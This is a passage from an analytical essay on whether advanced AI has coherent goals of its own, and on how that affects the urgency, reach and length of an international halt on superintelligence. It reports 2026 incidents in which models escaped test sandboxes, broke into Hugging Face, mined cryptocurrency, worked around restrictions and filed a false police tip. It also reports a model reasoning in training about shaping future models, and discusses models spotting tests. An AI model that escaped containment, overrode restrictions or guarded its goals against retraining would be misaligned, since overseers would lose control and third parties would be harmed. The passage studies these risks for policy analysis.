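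On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move steadily towards it. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

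A model can become more incoherent by this measure even as its answers vary less. In an invented example, a model's error falls from 40 to 10 as it improves, with the bias part falling from 20 to 2 and the variance part from 20 to 8. Its incoherence rises from 50% to 80% because variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

The method also can't easily detect the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. All the main tasks had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They say that if developers rewarded the wrong thing, consistent error might come to dominate as models improved. A system can also vary its actions while pursuing a single goal. An AI with the goal of getting internet access might try a different way of getting it on every run, and counting how often its actions differed would make it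 look incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues note that random errors pile up over a long task unless something corrects them, which is close to Soares's argument about obstacles. Their experiments used models from 2025. AI has since become much better at long tasks, which might have reduced the random share of errors, so the study would be worth repeating on the strongest models of late 2026. But we would expect a system to correct errors within a task whether its goal was assigned or its own.

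### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped from a test. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company was measuring how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead attacked the systems around the test, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it learned who was responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but some observers called the incident the first real case of people losing control of an AI.

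Kaplan finds it reassuring that the model finished its task and reported back. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, is more worried in *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026). He says the models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out "but they did it anyway", and that they apparently escaped before they had any plan for using the internet. He thinks a model seeks this kind of freedom because it helps with whatever the model is trying to do.

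Kaplan and Ladish could both be right. If Ladish's account is accurate, the case is a striking example of instrumental convergence, since the models gained a useful resource before they had a particular use for it. Still, they seem to have been pursuing the goal OpenAI had assigned. They ignored limits they apparently understood, which is worse than misunderstanding them, but nobody has shown that they had any goal beyond succeeding in the test.

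Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure environment again in September, despite the improvements the company had made since July. A repeated escape is harder to dismiss as a random error. It suggests that the agents have a stable tendency to get past barriers, which is not the same as having a purpose.

*When the sandbox isn't safe* also mentions a less famous case from March that looks more like a system having its own goal. Developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found a model trying to mine cryptocurrency, apparently without being asked, after it had connected to an outside server without permission. Money is useful for almost anything, but a single attempt to get it doesn't show a lasting aim. It would be stronger evidence if the model had tried again during unrelated work or had spent the money on something.

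*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, described a broader set of cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam.

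These cases look like overzealous work on assigned tasks. A false murder tip serves no obvious lasting aim. The cases still support the claim that systems trained to overcome obstacles may treat a person's restrictions as obstacles too.

Six days later, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that during training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would affect the models that came after it. It seemed to be trying to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

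Of the three main cases, this is the closest to the imaginary AI that behaved well in tests to protect its interest in chess. A system that is trying only to finish its current task has no reason to care what later models will be like. The reasoning also fits Gallow's finding that rational agents tend to preserve their desires. But the model reasoned this way only occasionally, and the goals it seemed to protect were ones it attributed to its developers. Some of the reasoning may also be the kind of imitation Drexler describes, learned from stories about AI that resists retraining. Apollo's report is a reason to look for coherent goals in other models, but it is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has them.

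### How to tell whose goal it is

Researchers could distinguish an assigned goal from a system's own by changing the assignment and seeing what stays the same.

| Test | Overzealous about an assigned goal | Pursuing a goal of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Give it an unrelated task | It breaks rules only where that helps with the new task | It keeps working towards the old end |
| Make the forbidden step useless for the task | It leaves the step out | It takes the step anyway |
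| Cancel the task halfway | It stops, unless it treats the order as an obstacle | It carries on, perhaps secretly |
| Announce that retraining will change its aims | It carries on with the task | It tries to influence the retraining |

Suppose researchers gave a model 1,000 varied tasks, each with an opportunity to gain forbidden internet access, and arranged that access would help with only half of them. The assigned goals would explain the model's behaviour if it took access in 50 of the 500 tasks where access helped and in none of the others, but not if it took access in 50 of each. In that case, the researchers would have to check what the model did with the access, because a confused model might also take it at random. If it used the access for many unconnected things, its behaviour would be incoherent, but if it kept copying itself to the same outside server, it would be hard to deny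 that it had a goal.

Finding coherent goals in a model would be more informative than failing to find them. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognise when someone is testing them, and a model with a goal worth hiding would have a reason to behave well. Researchers could reduce this problem by also examining ordinary use and looking for signs of the goal inside the model, but they couldn't remove it completely, especially for systems much more capable than themselves.

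An AI can be dangerously persistent without having goals that last from one task to the next. The models that broke into Hugging Face only had to keep pursuing an objective for the length of a test. A model that expresses conflicting values when asked about them can still focus on a single task. As companies give AI longer tasks, it can persist for longer without any goal of its own.

Incoherent systems could also cause trouble through numbers. If a company made a million runs a day and one in 10,000 tried to get past its limits, there would be 100 attempts a day. But the attempts would have no common purpose, and people could deal with many of them as they deal with accidents and ordinary break-ins. A takeover would presumably require many copies of an AI to work towards compatible ends for months while people tried to stop them. Coherent goals could lead them to do this, but so could an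 assignment. For example, a company might tell thousands of agents to maximise its profits for the next five years, and they might treat a later order to stop as an obstacle.

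## How the urgency, reach and length of a halt change without AI goals

Nobody yet knows how likely a superintelligence is to have coherent goals, and on the evidence so far, one well-informed person might put the chance at 90% and another at 5%. Governments may have to decide whether to impose a halt before researchers settle the question. They would have to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify a halt, which countries it must cover, how soon it should start and when it should end. Whether a superintelligence would have goals matters far more to some of these judgements than to others.

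### How much risk would remain

If *g* is the chance that a superintelligence would have coherent goals of its own, and *h* and *k* are the chances of an irreversible catastrophe with and without them, the total risk is

*g* × *h* + (1 − *g*) × *k*.

If, for illustration, *h* is 40% and *k* is 3%, the total risk is about 36% when *g* is 90%, 12% when *g* is 25%, and 5% when *g* is 5%. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and the total reaches 10% when *g* is about 19%.

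Changing *k* makes almost no difference to someone who is confident that AI will have goals, but a large difference to a sceptic:

| Chance of coherent goals (*g*) | Total risk if *k* = 1% | If *k* = 3% | If *k* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 36% | 37% |
| 25% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 12% |
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Someone might put *k* at 10% because an obedient superintelligence seems likely to make its owner a permanent dictator. That person reaches MIRI's figure without relying on the claim about goals, though Scher and colleagues were talking about extinction, which is probably worse than permanent dictatorship.

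They don't treat 10% as a dividing line, either. They point out that the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. By that standard, 3% is unacceptable too. But a ban isn't always the best response to an unacceptable risk. Governments usually guard against nuclear accidents by regulating power stations strictly, not by banning them.

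A government therefore has to ask how much more a halt would achieve than milder measures, such as limiting access to the strongest systems. Suppose both would remove half of the risk that doesn't come from AI's goals, but a halt would remove three quarters of the risk from goals and milder measures only a tenth. With *h* at 40% and *k* at 3%, a halt would lower the total risk by 23 percentage points more than milder measures if *g* is 90%, by 6.5 points more if *g* is 25%, and by 1.3 points more if *g* is 5%.

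If the halt's drawbacks were as bad as a two-point risk of catastrophe, it would be worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the last. If AI could not have goals, the halt would achieve nothing that milder measures didn't. But this assumes the milder measures work. If they did nothing to stop a would-be dictator and *k* was 10%, a halt would be worth five points even with *g* at zero.

### Whether a country would gain by building it

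Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country because any country left out could continue developing AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates don't depend on whether AI has goals, but AI's goals do affect whether governments would want to join a halt and would comply with it.

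Imagine two countries, A and B, each of which can build a superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented scores for how well each country does, with A's score first. If any superintelligence would ruin everyone, including its builder, the scores might be:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −15, −15 |
| **A builds** | −15, −15 | −15, −15 |

Country A can never gain by building superintelligence. If country B holds back, A would destroy itself by building it, and if B builds it, A's choice makes no difference. Restraint serves each country's interests, so the main purpose of a treaty would be to assure each government that the others understand the danger.

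If a superintelligence would obey its builder, the scores might be:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by building, whether or not B builds. It scores 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true of B, so both build and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would score if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would have to remove the advantage of cheating, because each government would be tempted to cheat even if it trusted the other to comply.

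Miotti is right that no country has an interest in building superintelligence if it would ruin its builder. But an obedient superintelligence would overpower only the governments its owner chose, and many governments might want one.

Real governments would probably be unsure which table described their situation. Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence ruins everyone, and suppose that otherwise it obeys. If B holds back, A's average score from building is 5 × (1 − *q*) − 15 × *q*, which drops below 3, its score for also holding back, once *q* is more than 10%. So a modest chance of ruin removes the temptation to build alone. But if B builds anyway, A still does slightly better by building too, because it scores 1 instead of 0 if the superintelligence obeys and loses everything in either case if it doesn't.

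This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to build if the other builds. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using its own illustrative scores. Each country gets 5 if neither races, but if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation and a race are both stable outcomes in such a game.

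A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why danger might not end a race that has already started. The first country to deploy human-level AI receives

π × (1 − *S*) × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*,

where π is the chance that the AI is aligned, *V* is what it is worth, *S* is the share left for the country that comes second, *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of building it. If the country in second place suffers the same damage, it receives π × *S* × *V* − (1 − π) × *D*. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of being first, π × (1 − 2*S*) × *V* − *I*, and *D* has disappeared. A government that is sure somebody will build the AI would therefore compare only the prize with the cost, however terrible the catastrophe might be. Proof that AI had no goals of its own would raise π, making it more attractive to be first.

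In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use game theory to analyse a moratorium. One of the colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, campaigns for a ban. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they explain that a moratorium can serve a country's self-interest under certain conditions, but that whether those conditions hold today is a separate question. This position seems more defensible than Miotti's because it allows for governments that expect to control what they build.

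In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a 95% chance that AI brings its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance that it kills everyone. They admit that such a government might be reckless enough to take that risk, though they think the real odds are far worse. In the invented game, a lone builder facing a 5% chance of ruin gets an average score of 4, so it does better by building. A more cautious government that scored ruin at −95 would expect 0 and hold back.

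A government that cautious might hold back even if AI had no goals, because a 3% chance of ruin would be enough to deter it. But an obedient superintelligence could cause some catastrophes that aren't catastrophes for everyone. A leader who expects to become a permanent dictator won't count that dictatorship as ruin. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He says a president or the head of an AI company might be tempted to race, while nearly everyone else should be terrified of the result.

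Yudkowsky and Soares would deter a reckless leader with threats. If the major powers believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, they could threaten to meet any attempt with force. In the game where AI obeys its builder, a penalty of more than 2 for building alone would make holding back the better choice as long as the other country held back. However, the countries making the threat would have to mean it, and if they believed that AI was obedient, they would be enforcing a rule that each of them wanted to break. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and doubts that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

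In his talk on MIRI's proposal, Scher compares it with nuclear arms control, but notes that nuclear weapons give their owner a strategic advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A superintelligence without goals of its own would be more like a nuclear weapon in this respect. Countries have still managed to limit some weapons they wanted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs and offered other countries access to nuclear energy. A similar bargain over obedient superintelligence might be easier to reach than a worldwide ban, but it would leave a few governments with the power that many supporters of a ban fear most.

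The leading country would also be hard to persuade. If A were almost certain to win a race to build obedient AI, A might score 4.5 and B 0.5 when both build. A would then prefer the race to mutual restraint, and B would have to offer A something to stop. The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept a slowdown partly because it is behind. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could be allowed to keep its lead in computing power in return for sharing its algorithms.

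Even a country that leads in AI has some reasons to hold back that don't involve AI's goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the United States goads China into a race, China could win, the two countries could end up in a war that might turn nuclear, or AI itself could win. Only the last danger requires AI to have aims that conflict with ours. The paper adds that, so far, only the US government seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, the most useful thing it could do might be to stop promoting that idea.

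### Why the chance to enforce a halt may not last

MIRI's argument for urgency is largely about enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. At that rate, the same training would take about 1/240 as much computation after five years (3⁵ = 243). If a dangerous model took 100,000 advanced chips to train today, about 400 chips could train it in the same time five years from now, and two could do it after ten years. Scher says that one of these chips uses about as much electricity as an average home. Inspectors would find it hard to miss a building that used as much power as a city, but 400 chips would use no more than a village, and two would fit under a desk.

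Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention could arrive with little warning. An entirely different way of building AI might need far fewer chips. Governments that come to see the military value of superintelligence might also start building secret data centres.

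None of this depends on whether AI has goals, since even a harmless calculator would become easier to build in secret as the methods improved. For the same reason, the argument can't show that a halt is justified. It gives a reason to hurry only if there is a separate reason to halt.

People who aren't sure whether they will want a halt can still have a reason to prepare for one now, because the evidence about AI's goals may arrive too late to use. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If there is a one in five chance that governments will want a halt in five years, keeping that option open is worth up to a fifth of the halt's value. Registering chips and training inspectors, which are part of the off switch that Barnett and Scher recommend, might well cost less than that.

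A register of large clusters would not keep a halt possible for long, because as algorithms improved, smaller clusters would be enough to build superintelligence. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict research on better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Someone who doubts that AI will have goals could reasonably support the register and oppose the research restrictions. But if those doubts turned out to be wrong, it might be too late for a halt that lasted decades.

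Another of Scher's arguments for stopping soon depends more on AI's goals. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver should brake because he doesn't know where the edge is. The comparison works well if a superintelligence would resist correction. If it would stop when told to, going too far might be more like driving into a ditch, which could still kill somebody but which other drivers could learn to avoid.

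Stopping early would have a practical advantage whether or not AI has goals, because Scher and colleagues expect that controlling the use of a dangerous model would take more intrusive inspections than preventing its training. A stolen model that designs plagues on request would be as hard to track down as one with goals of its own.

### What would have to happen before a halt could end

Supporters of a halt have proposed several conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues say that the exact details remain open to debate, but they list some conditions that governments might choose. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement has only two. Some of these conditions would become much easier to meet if researchers proved that superintelligence could not have goals of its own:

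| Condition for lifting the halt | Proposed by | Would proof that AI has no goals meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years | Scher and colleagues | Mostly |
| Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work | Scher and colleagues | Mostly |
| Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI | Scher and colleagues | No |
| A cautious development project under global monitoring | Scher and colleagues | No |
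| Progress on unemployment, concentrated power and instability (optional) | Scher and colleagues | No |
| Broad scientific consensus on safety and control | Future of Life Institute | Partly |
| Strong public buy-in | Future of Life Institute | No, though it might help |

The answer for the alignment conditions is "mostly" because a system with no goals of its own could still misunderstand an instruction or carry it out too literally.

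Scher and colleagues want the option of a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but worry that it might not be enough. Governments could end a long agreement early if they learned that a shorter one was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. If AI had no goals, it would be hard to justify planning for a halt nearly that long.

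But a halt that doesn't depend on the claim that AI will have goals might last a long time, because it might have no clear end point. Alignment is at least partly a technical problem, so researchers might eventually agree that they have solved it. But no experiment could show that a government with an obedient superintelligence, or any later government, will never abuse it. The public might also never consent to superintelligence. Governments would have to decide how much remaining danger to tolerate, as they do with other technologies, and they would probably disagree.

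### Waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario of how its proposed delay might work, presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal between the United States and China. Under the deal, both countries declare their AI chips and put them in data centres that the other can audit. Companies publish how they train their models but keep the weights private. AI continues to improve until the mid-2030s, when it is about as good as the best human experts at nearly every job. Governments then stop it from becoming more capable and put enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.

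The decision to go further depends mainly on the results of that work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could keep extending the pause if researchers had not found a reliable solution. He would also extend it if society was in chaos or the agreement looked stable, and shorten it if the agreement seemed about to collapse. Of these considerations, only the state of alignment research has much to do with AI's goals.

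In *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the project's writing, explains why it doesn't recommend waiting much longer. One reason is that agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The project also estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using them might achieve a decisive advantage after more than a decade. AI would also keep getting cheaper to train, which MIRI cites as a reason to start a halt soon and Alexander as a reason to finish one before it becomes unenforceable.

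The best length for a halt could depend on AI's goals, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that every five years of research halves the risk from those goals, and that every year of waiting adds one percentage point of risk from a broken agreement or a secret project. With *h* still at 40%, for someone who puts *g* at 90%, the risk from AI's goals starts at 36%, and the halt should last about twelve years. If *g* is 25%, this risk starts at 10%, and the halt should last a little over two years. If *g* is 5%, it starts at 2%, and even the first year of waiting would add more risk than it removed.

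Twelve years is close to the project's recommendation, and Kokotajlo says the project's own, much more detailed modelling pointed to about ten years. The simple calculation leaves out the time governments might use to prepare for misuse or concentrated power. Someone who thought governments would use that time well could justify a longer wait at any value of *g*.

Nate Soares likes Plan A better than any other positive vision he has seen, but doubts that it would work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He would prefer to shut down the development of more capable AI completely. The team behind Plan A has some sympathy with this view but, according to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, thinks that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within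 a decade or so. Soares's objection would be much weaker if AI had no goals of its own, because AIs doing alignment research would have no reason to mislead the people they worked for, though they could still make mistakes, as human researchers could.

Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments follow it. That is more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. He and his co-authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt anything like the plan.

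The halt would do less for people whose main worry is that AI will replace them. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government supports everyone with a "citizen's dividend". Someone who fears gradual disempowerment more than a takeover would want governments to stop AI development earlier or restrict how companies use AI.

In Alexander's account of the ending, people give AI control of the nuclear missiles once they are sure it is aligned, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy. If someone attempts a coup and orders a launch, the AI refuses. An AI that did whatever its owner said would not provide this protection. Developers could give it a fixed rule against helping with coups, but then whoever could change the rule would have the power. To guard against tyrants, an AI might need stable aims that no single person could alter. Governments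 that wanted this protection would have to wait until researchers knew how to give AI the right aims, even if AI never acquired any by itself.
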